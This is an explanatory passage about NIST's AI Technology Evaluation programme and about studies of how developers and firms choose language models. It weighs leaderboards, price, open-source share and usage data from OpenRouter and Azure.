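NIST announced its AI Technology Evaluation programme on 27 July 2026. NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs the programme, rather than CAISI, which is another part of NIST. The first three image-analysis tasks involve quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*; NIST).

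NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lets organisations contribute data as well as models. A buyer that contributes data can get measurements of top models on its own data and task without having to run the evaluation. For example, a hospital with an unusual kind of scan could in principle get a private test that it lacked the staff to build. Few buyers are likely to get this for now, because the first of the programme's four phases accepts only "a very limited number" of additional tests and models.

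NIST will publish the results but doesn't endorse any product, and it warns that performance may differ on other data or tasks. Participation is voluntary, so a developer who expects a poor result can choose not to take part. A model's absence from the table doesn't show buyers whether it is strong or weak.

### How companies actually choose

There is little good evidence that buyers follow a procedure like this one, or that leaderboards determine what they buy. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) reports interviews with eight computer science researchers. Seven said they chose models mainly on the recommendation of people they knew, and five had known little or nothing about leaderboards. Seven wanted leaderboards to show cost. The interviews help explain how people think about rankings, but eight researchers recruited mostly through one Canadian university can't represent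 corporate buyers.

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) studied usage from January to April 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers can reach hundreds of models. Usage of new models rose quickly and settled within weeks. The model with the better score and lower price didn't always get more use. Developers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Claude cost $3 per million tokens and scored 60.4% on a programming benchmark, while Gemini cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%.

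This is weak evidence that buyers ignore benchmarks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro only about two and a half weeks before the data end, and OpenRouter at first offered a free version with a usage cap. Some developers may also have preferred Claude for good reasons the benchmark didn't measure.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, added data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service and found that open-source models cost about 90% less than closed ones of the same measured intelligence. Yet open-source models' share of tokens stayed below 30%, according to a passage quoted in whoisnnamdi's *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. If buyers cared only about benchmark scores and price, that share should have been much higher. Buyers may also value reliability, support or data protection, distrust the scores, or choose out of habit. The data can't separate these explanations.

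Buyers moved to more capable models during 2025. The median intelligence score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44, according to a later version of the study quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. Buyers may have consulted rankings or simply upgraded to the next model from the same company. Fradkin's data fit the second explanation in at least one case, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet seemed to take its users mainly from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

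Fradkin found that popular apps used a mix of models, whereas Demirer and colleagues found that most firms concentrated on one, although the share using several had grown. These findings can both be true because an app's total combines the choices of many users. A firm that relies on one model has more to lose from a bad choice, so it has more reason to run its own test.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a leaderboard. Surveys by companies that sell models or evaluations would be a poor substitute, because those companies have an interest in the answers and often survey their own customers. A better study could track model use soon after an index changes its formula. Some models then move up or down the ranking although neither they nor their prices have changed, so a shift in their use would be fairly good evidence that buyers follow the ranking.
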